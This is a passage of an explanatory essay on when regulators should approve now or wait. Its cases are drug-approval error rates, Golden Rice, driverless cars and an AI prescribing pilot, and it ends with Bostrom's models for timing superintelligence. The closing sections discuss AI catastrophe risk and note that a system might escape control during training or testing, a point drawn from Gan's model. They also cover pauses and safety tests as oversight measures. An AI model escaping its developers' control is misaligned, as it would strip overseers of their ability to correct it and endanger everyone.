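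The high rates for deadly diseases depend on a generous estimate of *B*. Montazerhodjat and Lo use the whole burden of the disease, as if each patient denied a working drug had been denied a cure. Few new drugs for pancreatic cancer come close to a cure. If a working drug removed only a tenth of the burden, *B* would be about the same as *H*, and the optimal false-approval rate in a trial of the same size would fall from 28% to about 8%.

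The estimate of *H* is just as rough, because it is an average over all medical treatment and a cancer drug may be far more toxic than average. Making *H* five times as large while keeping the original *B* reduces the optimal rate to about 12%. Both corrected rates are still well above 2.5%, so the claim that the usual standard is too strict for pancreatic cancer is better supported than any particular replacement for it.

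Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patient representatives, possibly joined by carers, doctors, company executives and officials, advise the FDA on which figures to use. Its members would disagree, because a dying patient may care little about side effects that could expose a company's shareholders to huge lawsuits. The FDA would keep the final decision so that no group could manipulate the result. Even if patients answer a survey honestly, their answers will miss some of the harm, because people weighing their own risks have no reason to count those who stop taking other medicines after a scandal.

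### How much depends on the prior

The assumed 50/50 odds that a drug works, which statisticians call a prior, affect the result even more. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% increases the optimal false-approval rate, the share of ineffective drugs that would be approved, from 27.9% to 51.2%. This is partly because the best trial shrinks to roughly 700 patients per group.

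Montazerhodjat and Lo argue that the FDA should use better priors than 50/50, because it sees confidential data from many companies and knows which types of drug tend to fail. Better priors would make the method more accurate but each decision harder for outsiders to check.

Another problem is the assumption that a drug either works or does not. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, objects to framing trials this way because effects vary between people and situations, and what matters is their size. A drug with half the assumed benefit fits neither hypothesis, and the loss from refusing it would be smaller than *B*.

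### Which products companies submit

The bar can also change the prior probability that a submitted product is good, because a lower bar may attract bad products that companies would otherwise have abandoned. In Carpenter and Ting's model, companies know more about their products than the regulator, which cannot reliably screen out products just below its standard.

Suppose approval is worth 10 to a company and a trial costs 2. A company that knows its drug is useless has no reason to run a trial with a 2.5% false-approval rate, because the expected reward is only 0.25. At 27.9%, the expected reward is 2.79, which exceeds the cost. If enough companies run trials of drugs they know are useless, the share of tested drugs that work might fall from 50% to 25%. With that prior and a trial of the same size, the optimal rate for pancreatic cancer falls to about 16%. But at 16% the expected reward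 is only 1.6, so these companies would drop out again. The regulator has to settle at about 20%, where their expected reward roughly equals the cost of the trial.

When companies know much more than the regulator, deterrence thus gives the regulator a reason to be stricter than the simple rule. This reason is weaker when companies are as uncertain as the regulator, or when trials cost so much that no company would test a drug it expected to fail.

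In Carpenter and Ting's model, bad products approved after short testing tend to come from companies with low testing costs, which are usually large. Those approved after long testing tend to come from smaller companies, because the regulator assumes that a company willing to pay for so many tests has a good product. Larger companies therefore don't necessarily submit worse products, and a bar that takes the company into account would have to consider both the company's size and how long it tested the product.

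### Tabarrok's argument for a lower bar

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks Montazerhodjat and Lo understate the harm caused by caution. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the free-market foundation FEE, he argues that they treat the supply of drugs as fixed, although larger trials make research more expensive and lead companies to develop fewer drugs. A false refusal therefore prevents the drug from saving lives and also discourages future research, while a false approval at least rewards companies for trying.

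A lower bar for approval brings in more companies but weakens the deterrent against developing useless drugs. Which effect is larger depends on what the extra companies would develop. Lowering the bar increases the number of good drugs if it makes honest but uncertain research profitable, but a bar low enough to make useless drugs profitable encourages companies to develop those too.

Tabarrok also argues that the model stops at the decision, whereas doctors and researchers keep learning about a drug after approval. Regulators can correct a false approval, but he says that false refusals are almost never corrected. The ability to correct false approvals is a good reason to use a smaller *H*, provided the correction comes quickly, which it did not with Vioxx. His claim about refusals is too strong, because the FDA's published letters include more than 200 refusals of drugs that it later approved.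 The claim fits drugs that companies abandon after a refusal better than those they resubmit.

His third point is that patients differ. A disease that is mild on average can severely disable some people, and a bar set for the average patient is too high for them. Tabarrok concludes that the FDA should require large trials but set low thresholds, and act more like a consumer magazine that rates drugs without banning them. But differences between patients can also justify a higher bar, as they did for the risk-averse patients in the heart-failure study. Letting each patient choose would serve both groups only if patients and doctors could judge the evidence well, which Tabarrok admits is debatable.

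His proposal for graded approvals, such as approval with a prominent warning, is easier to defend. A warning that keeps vulnerable patients from taking a drug reduces *H* while leaving the drug available to everyone else, so it lowers the bar for approval even for a regulator that rejects the rest of his argument.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA has begun to consider rules of this kind for drugs. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft it published in January, describes how companies might use Bayesian methods to produce the main evidence for a drug. The FDA labels the draft non-binding and "not for implementation".

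In a Bayesian trial, success usually means that the probability of a large enough benefit exceeds some minimum, which plays the same role as *H*/(*H* + *B*). The draft describes three ways to set this minimum:

- **Keep the usual error rate.** The company chooses the minimum so that a useless drug still has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.
- **Use the probability directly.** If the trial and earlier evidence together give a 98% chance that the drug works, the FDA and the company decide whether a 2% chance of failure is acceptable for that disease.
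- **Minimise the expected loss.** The criterion weighs the consequences of approving an ineffective drug against those of "not approving an effective drug", and may take into account the severity of the disease and the other treatments available.

The last option, Montazerhodjat and Lo's approach, would let a company and the agency agree before a trial on how much a false refusal matters, but the draft includes no suggested values for the loss from a false refusal or a false approval. Under the simple rule, requiring a 98% chance that a drug works makes sense only if a false approval is 49 times as harmful as a false refusal.

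RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that public comments broadly supported the draft, with some requests for clarification. The drug industry's main American trade group praised it. But the statisticians Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd warned that letting companies choose their own priors could make trials less objective. A commenter on Gelman's article called this a conflict of interest and suggested that the regulator should specify the prior.

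Gelman replied that companies already choose many parts of a trial, including the size of the effect they plan to detect, and that they can choose the prior too if they justify it and the regulator checks it. He and two colleagues also recommend stating the prior clearly and showing how much it affects the result. In the pancreatic cancer example, moving the prior from 50% to 60% nearly doubled the optimal false-approval rate, which supports the critics' concern about who chooses the prior. The draft recommends, but does not require, that companies specify and justify their priors in advance, and it allows sceptical priors for types of drug that have often failed before.

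## When waiting for more evidence is worth its cost

The bar of *H*/(*H* + *B*) leaves out the answer "later". If approving now looks better than refusing, waiting for a period *T* makes sense only if

loss during *T* + expected loss of the best decision at *T* < expected loss of approving now.

The loss during *T* is what people go without while they wait, multiplied by the chance that the proposal is good. The second term covers mistakes that are still possible after new evidence arrives, because studies are sometimes wrong. The right-hand side is (1 − *p*) × *H*, as before. If refusing now looks better than approving now, the approver should instead compare waiting with the expected loss from refusing, *p* × *B*.

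Suppose a new drug has a 60% chance of being good, and something better will replace it in ten years. Each year that a good drug stays off the market or a bad one stays on it causes a loss of 10. Approving the drug now has an expected loss of 40% × 100 = 40. A study would give the right answer 90% of the time, whether the drug is good or bad.

| Length of study | Loss while waiting | Loss from mistakes after the study | Total |
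|---|---|---|---|
| **1 year** | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| **3 years** | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| **6 years** | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| **8 years** | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The approver should wait for a study that takes less than six years and approve now if it takes longer. Waiting helps only because of the study. An approver who waits a year without learning anything and then approves the application has an expected loss of 6 + 36 = 42, compared with 36 for approving at once.

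A perfect study could prevent at most the loss of 40 from approving now. Each year of waiting causes a loss of 6, so no study could justify waiting more than six years and eight months. An approver can calculate this limit without guessing how accurate the study will be.

### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) examines two kinds of irreversibility, "sunk costs" and "sunk benefits". A rule that makes power stations install filters creates a sunk cost because they cannot recover the money, which is a reason to wait until the harm from pollution is clearer. But some pollution stays in the air or water for decades, so cutting it early brings a sunk benefit that nobody can obtain later. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both. Ignoring sunk costs makes it too favourable to acting now, and ignoring sunk benefits makes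 it too favourable to waiting.

In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always leads to more delay. In the simplest one, a government should wait until the damage reaches a multiple of the level that would justify the policy under certainty, and that multiple grows with uncertainty. With a discount rate of 4% and no trend in the damage, the multiple is 1.4 if the damage typically fluctuates by 10% a year, and 2 if it fluctuates by 20%.

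This result depends on what the government can undo. Adopting the policy commits it to the whole future cost, while waiting a month commits it only to that month's pollution. Pindyck concedes that treating every cost of adoption as sunk "may be extreme". He also cites the economist Charles Kolstad, who found that uncertainty can favor either acting sooner or waiting when the cost of acting is at least partly sunk.

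In drug approval, waiting can be harder to reverse than approving, because a regulator can withdraw a drug after a month but cannot undo the deaths from a month's delay. Irreversibility favours whichever choice would do less permanent harm over that month.

### Patients treated while research continues

Health economists must decide whether waiting for evidence is worthwhile when they advise health services on paying for a treatment. Eckermann and Willan (2007), in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, list three options for a treatment that looks worthwhile but uncertain: adopt it, adopt it and run a trial, or delay and run a trial. In *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008), they show that if adoption is irreversible, delay is better than adoption only when the expected value of the trial's evidence exceeds its cost, including the health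 patients lose by going without the treatment in the meantime. In another 2008 article, they add that accounting for the time a trial takes makes trials less likely to be worthwhile and reduces the optimal trial size.

If adoption is reversible, adopting the treatment while studying it may be the best option. In the new drug example, approving the drug and running a two-year study has an expected loss of 16, compared with 20 for waiting and 40 for approving it without a study. This assumes that withdrawing the drug causes no loss. The study has a 42% chance of leading to a withdrawal, so waiting becomes the better choice if a withdrawal causes a loss of more than about 9.5.

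It also assumes that the study still takes place after approval. Griffin, Claxton and colleagues (2011) argue in *Dangerous omissions* that adoption often prevents this. The manufacturer has less reason to pay for a trial, doctors may think it unethical to withhold an adopted treatment from half the participants, and patients who can get the treatment anyway have little reason to enrol. In the example, waiting is the better choice if the two-year study would certainly finish without approval but has less than an 83% chance of finishing after it.

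*Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies* (Griffin, 2010) applies this argument to a treatment for ovarian cancer. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by health. Adopting the treatment gains 0.032 QALYs per patient, after subtracting the health that the money could have bought for other people. Resolving all uncertainty about the treatment would gain later patients up to another 0.032 QALYs each.

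Suppose there are 1,000 new patients a year for ten years, and adoption would end research that otherwise has an 80% chance of being finished. Without discounting, the two sides compare as follows.

| When the research would report | QALYs gained by adopting now | QALYs lost with the evidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After 2 years** | 115 | 205 | Wait |
| **After 5 years** | 192 | 128 | Adopt now |

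A longer trial leaves more patients untreated while it runs and fewer who can benefit from its results. The estimates of the value of research are also upper limits, since no real trial settles every doubt. In Griffin's calculation, a price cut that reduced the treatment's total cost by 3% would just justify immediate adoption despite the loss of the two-year trial. A health service that weighs adoption against lost research in this way therefore gives manufacturers a reason to lower the price or provide better evidence, which they would not have if it adopted anything with a positive expected benefit.

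### Golden Rice in India

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year worldwide, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers had a prototype in 1999, but by 2013 no country had approved the rice. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that India lost about 1.4 million life-years because of a ten-year delay.

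These "life-years" are disability-adjusted, meaning they combine years lost to early death with years of illness, weighted by severity. India lost about 2.3 million of them a year to vitamin A deficiency, including those from about 71,600 child deaths. In the pessimistic scenario that Wesseler and Zilberman used, Golden Rice would save 204,000 a year, or about 9% of the total. Over ten years, that comes to 2.04 million.

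The headline figure is lower because Wesseler and Zilberman discounted future health by 3% a year. They valued an endless stream of benefits at 5.57 million life-years if it started in 2002 and 4.14 million if it started in 2012, a difference of 1.42 million. About three-quarters of the benefit comes from preventing permanent harms, such as death and blindness, and the rest from preventing conditions that patients can recover from.

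Farmers in India would have taken up the new seed gradually, so many of the estimated 1.4 million lost life-years fall after 2012, when use of the rice is ten years behind where it could have been. The calculation therefore has the same weakness as Kazman's argument about slow uptake of drugs. It also depends on vitamin A deficiency remaining common long enough for the rice to matter.

Wesseler and Zilberman then applied a version of the waiting rule to ask how much harm the Indian government must have feared. They valued each life-year at only $500, which made the rice worth $2.76 billion after the costs of promoting it and maintaining the varieties. They assumed a 50% chance that the fears would prove unfounded, and that the answer would take ten years on average to arrive. Waiting was then worth

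50% × $2.76 billion × 0.1/(0.1 + 0.03) ≈ $1.07 billion,

where 0.1 is the yearly chance of getting the answer and 0.03 is the discount rate. Waiting was better only if the feared costs came to more than 2.76 − 1.07 ≈ $1.7 billion, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. Even this may be too low. The calculation charges the full feared cost to immediate approval, although there is a 50% chance that the fears are unfounded. If $1.7 billion is the expected cost, the harm would have to be about $3.4 billion if the fears proved true.

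The same formula gives opponents a reason to raise new doubts just before a decision. If the government expects an answer in two years instead of ten, waiting looks cheaper, and feared costs of about $1.5 billion are enough to justify it. But a regulator who agrees to wait two more years whenever someone raises a doubt may wait ten years without ever deciding that a ten-year wait was worthwhile. Each extension should therefore count toward the limit on the total wait, unless the new doubt is serious enough to change the odds.

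The main objection to the estimate is that it starts in 2002, when Golden Rice was not ready for farmers. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected it to be ready by then, and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Because each genetic modification needed its own approval, developers bred a single modified line into local varieties instead of working on many lines at once. That probably explains some of the lost time, but nobody knows how much. If the rice could have been ready in 2007, the undiscounted loss by 2012 falls from 2.04 million to about 1 million life-years.

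Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kg of Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A. That figure assumes the child gets none from other food. Different lines of the rice also contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, so if the 3 kg figure applies to the weakest line, the child would need only about 140 g of the strongest. A feeding study later found that 60 g a day would give Chinese children aged six to eight about 60% of the recommended amount of vitamin A. But the richer lines came after the prototype, so approval in 2002 might have given India a much less useful crop than the one it lacked by 2012.

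It is harder to estimate how many people would have eaten the rice. Families would have had to accept yellow rice, and the calculation includes $15.6 million for a campaign to persuade them. It also assumes that the rice removes only 9% of the burden, which allows for low uptake, but this is still a forecast about a food that nobody in India had bought. Critics also argued that supplements and better diets could solve the problem without the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman agreed that affordable alternatives would make it unnecessary, but noted that deficiency was still common in South Asia after many years of such programmes.

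The estimate is good evidence that the delay could have done great harm, but weak evidence for a total of 1.4 million. It also includes delay from causes other than a regulator's decision on a finished product. According to Wesseler and Zilberman, domestic opposition meant that by 2016 India was not considering the rice.

### Driverless cars

Waiting can also slow the learning that is supposed to justify it. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modelled what would happen if regulators kept driverless cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios for the United States.

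| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Cars go on sale** | 2020 | 2040 |
| **Safety at launch** | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| **About 90% safer** | By 2035 | By launch |
| **Driverless cars cover 80% of miles** | 2060 | 2070 |
| **Lives saved by 2070** | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The late launch leads to about 520,000 more deaths. The slightly safer cars of the first few years account for very little of this difference. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so if cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of the driving, they would save about 370 lives a year. By 2035 the early cars are as safe as the late ones will be when they go on sale in 2040. Most of the difference therefore comes from the early launch's head start in replacing human drivers, which takes decades in both scenarios.

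Kalra and Groves varied their assumptions about how fast driverless cars improve, how fast people buy them, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. Across 500 combinations, waiting never saved lives in the long run. At best, deaths were comparable whether the cars were released earlier or later, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths, according to the abstract of their report, *The Enemy of Good*. The two policies were about equal if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible because the software learns from driving. Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, but RAND stated that he had no influence on the work.

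Crash records from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, provide a partial test. A 2025 peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. In a 2026 update, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo put the reduction at 95%, or 55 fewer crashes. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo also reported 841 fewer crashes causing any injury, a reduction of 82%.

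Waymo's cars have therefore reached roughly the level of safety projected for 2035 in the early-launch scenario, without widespread use. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars have driven less than 0.01% of that in total. Since a small fleet was enough to produce much larger improvements, the case for selling cars that are only 10% safer is weaker. But holding back the cars that exist now is harder to justify. If cars that cut deaths by 80% did a tenth of the driving, they would save about 3,000 lives a year at the 2016 death rate.

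But that 80% is an assumption, because Waymo's record is too short to show how many deaths the cars prevent. At the national average, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is also uncertain, because it is based on about three events. Even if chance were the only source of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

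Waymo conducted the two later analyses itself, and Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The results may not apply to privately owned cars, snowy roads or other companies' software, whereas RAND modelled cars that people buy and drive across the country.

RAND also warned that an early crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. Kalra therefore thought the right time to launch was between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo continued to expand, so the backlash ended one company's service without stopping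 the others. An approver who fears such a reaction should include it in *H*, like the loss of trust after a bad drug approval.

### Approving part of a proposal

Waymo's gradual expansion shows an alternative to waiting. An approver can permit a limited version of a proposal, learn from it and then extend or withdraw the permission. This reduces the loss during *T*, because some people benefit immediately, and it limits the harm if the proposal turns out to be bad.

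Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, the agency may approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails. Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy reached patients this way.

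Accelerated approval is a bet that the confirming trial will finish and that the regulator will act on the result. Griffin notes that the completion of such research "is not guaranteed", and that regulators may be unable to get some kinds of evidence once a treatment is in general use. If the trial never finishes, a provisional approval based on weak evidence becomes permanent. In the new drug example, this raises the expected loss from 16 to 40.

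Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows that a completed trial can also come too late. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011. American doctors soon treated it as standard care, which made it hard to recruit women for a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and most participants came from Russia and Ukraine. In 2019 the trial found no benefit. The manufacturer contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw the drug, which stayed on the market without a confirmed benefit until 2023, twelve years after its approval.

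Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This helps most with recruitment, because patients join the trial before they can get the drug elsewhere. Another safeguard is to make approval expire. Conditional approvals in the European Union last one year, and the company has to apply for renewal. If the company has neglected the trial, the regulator can refuse to renew the approval instead of starting proceedings to withdraw it. But if the trial is late for a good reason, letting the approval lapse could take a useful drug away from patients, so the regulator still has to weigh that loss against the harm of keeping an ineffective drug on the market.

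Partial approval can also limit how independently a system acts. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a state-approved trial of software from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and supervision loosens in three stages:

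- **First 100 patients:** a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- **Up to the 500th patient:** physicians review the decisions afterwards.
- **After that:** physicians check a weekly sample.

In the first stage, a physician can catch a bad prescription before it does harm, and the approvals and corrections show how often the software is wrong. Patients already get part of the benefit because they avoid a visit. Refusing the pilot until the software had a long safety record would have made that record harder to obtain.

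Small stages cannot rule out rare harms, however. If 100 patients have no serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. If 500 patients have none, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one in 170. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a skin cream, because most side effects are mild and stop when the patient stops using it, but not for a drug with side effects as serious and hard to detect as practolol's.

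The stages protect patients only if physicians examine the prescriptions properly and poor results in one stage prevent the move to the next. If a physician approves the first 100 prescriptions without examining them, the clean record is little evidence of how well the software prescribes. Physicians will also miss harms that appear later unless someone follows up with the patients.

Some proposals cannot be tried in part. A city can admit fifty driverless taxis before it admits five thousand, but if flooding begins only above a certain water level, releasing a tenth of a dam's water would not show whether releasing all of it would flood the valley. For such proposals, the approver has to compare deciding now with waiting, or look for a test that does not require the action itself, such as a simulation.

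## The cost of delaying superintelligence

The largest estimates of what people lose by waiting concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that even a tiny gain in safety justifies an enormous delay in technological progress. His later working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), calculated that delays of more than a few years would often do people more harm than good. The conclusions differ mainly because the first paper counts everyone who might ever live, while the second counts only people alive now.

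### Why future generations favour safety

*Astronomical Waste* begins with the starlight that nobody uses. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so if people live for about a century, each second of delay in settling these stars forgoes

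10²³ ÷ 3.2 billion ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives,

or about 30 trillion. If the stars powered computers that ran simulated minds instead, Bostrom puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives per second.

This argument favors reducing existential risk over developing technology as fast as possible, because a delay loses only the first part of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as one percentage point of existential risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

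Delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the total risk, including the risk that something else destroys civilisation during the wait. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, weighs this danger against the progress of safety work. Suppose other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of doing so. Waiting another year would lower the 80% chance of success by 0.08 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the 20% risk by more than that.

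The argument also requires that creating additional happy people is good in itself. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who reject this would have to balance safety against speed, because faster progress might save some people who would otherwise die of old age.

### Counting only people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, so delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to about 62 million deaths if it could have prevented them all. Bostrom's 2026 paper therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

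His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Let *P* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if

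(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means *P* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the simple rule for approval with *H* = 40 years and *B* = 1,360 years, so the bar for the chance of success is only about 3%.

The 97% figure is based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom's formulas give lower limits under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
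|---|---|
| **1,400 years, all equally valuable** | 97% |
| **1,400 years, with diminishing value** | 93% |
| **1,400 years, discounted by 3% a year** | 44% |
| **Discounted, and life after launch is twice as good** | 72% |
| **Discounted, twice as good, with diminishing value** | 61% |
| **60 years instead of 1,400, all equally valuable** | 33% |

"Diminishing value" means that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. With the rate Bostrom takes from health economics, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. Discounting has a larger effect than diminishing value because, at 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as a year today.

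### How long to wait

Developers can usually delay superintelligence to give safety research time to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, each year of waiting reduces the risk by a fixed percentage, but about 2.5% of people die that year. At a risk of 20%, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. That is about 24 times the 0.08 points in the example that counted all future generations.

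Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% |
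|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 93% | None | None | None |
| **1%** | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| **5%** | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| **10%** | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| **50%** | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, people die during the wait for little benefit, and if it improves quickly, the safety work is soon finished.

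Discounting and quality of life can change the best launch date by decades. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours launching at once. Discounting future years by 3% makes the best delay 29 years, because most of the expected centuries of life then count for little. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. Diminishing value favours a longer wait.

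An average life expectancy of 40 years also hides a conflict between people with more and less time left to live. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the same formula, someone with 10 years left should want a launch after about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. But it would also expose the young to a risk they would be better off postponing.

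### A brief pause before deployment

In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once superintelligence exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that.

Suppose the risk at that point is 20%, the first year of research halves it, and each later year reduces it by 5%. An average person's chance of living to see a successful launch is

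- **With no pause:** 80%.
- **With a one-year pause:** 97.5% × 90% ≈ 88%.
- **With a two-year pause:** 97.5% × 97.5% × 90.5% ≈ 86%.

The best choice is to pause for a year. For many such cases, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Another of his models adds safety tests, which shorten the pause if the system keeps passing and extend it for more work if the system keeps failing.

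The main weakness of this plan is that the models assume all the danger from superintelligence comes at launch, although a system might also escape control during training or testing. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a danger that accumulates throughout development. A late pause cannot undo a catastrophe that has already happened, even if research at that stage is more productive. In Gan's scenario, a lab first spends all its computing power on safety research and then resumes development, finishing no more than a year late. This reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the lab's services over five years.

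The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, either. If it provides less than 57% of what Gan assumes, keeping the danger below the chosen limit requires a delay of more than a year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He therefore wants a pause as soon as possible and an international agreement to extend the slowdown.

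Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Hardware would keep improving, so progress after the pause could be dangerously abrupt. A temporary pause might also become permanent, because new decision-makers could each find reasons to wait a little longer. A pause by the leading company carries less of that risk because it ends when a competitor catches up, but for the same reason it may be too short to achieve much.

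By late 2026, bills in the United States and Britain proposed to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards were in place (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for legal limits on the pace of progress, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described American AI legislation as largely stalled.

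### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, *P* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper pointed out that, by the standard of the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if the other 3% get 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second outcome horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it, since the survivors could have children and rebuild.

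Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. The commenter answered that the later models can also favour launching at a high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic timing model favours a launch while the risk is still 32%. The objection therefore applies to the whole approach of adding up life-years, although the result is most shocking at 97%.

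Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. That distinction may excuse a government that fails to stop a developer, but it is a much weaker excuse for the developer, who would impose the risk on billions of people who never accepted it.

The comparison with surgery also fails on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. A majority could still impose the gamble on everyone else, but requiring its consent would at least show whether most people want the trade-off assumed on their behalf in the model.

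Häggström doubts that they do. He thinks most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and answers to such a strange question might be unreliable. But the models assume an answer too, because they count the length and quality of people's lives and leave out most of their other wishes, such as wanting humanity to survive.

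### How much future generations change the result

The 2026 paper's conclusion depends heavily on counting only existing people. Häggström finds this choice especially troubling from Bostrom, whose earlier writing helped make the welfare of distant generations a central concern in ethics. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which Bostrom promotes the bold claim that humanity should hurry but retreats, when challenged, to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a view he doesn't necessarily hold.

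In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not endorse this view as the whole of ethics. He defended studying it separately, as *Astronomical Waste* had studied the opposite view, because it could be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on protecting people in future millennia. Another commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

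Even limited concern for the future can justify a much longer delay. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching after 9 years gives the longest life expectancy, about 774 years. Giving up 10% of that allows a delay of about 22 years and halves the risk at launch, from 32% to 16%. Delaying somewhat beyond 9 years shortens existing people's life expectancy relatively little, while the risk to everyone who might come after them keeps falling.

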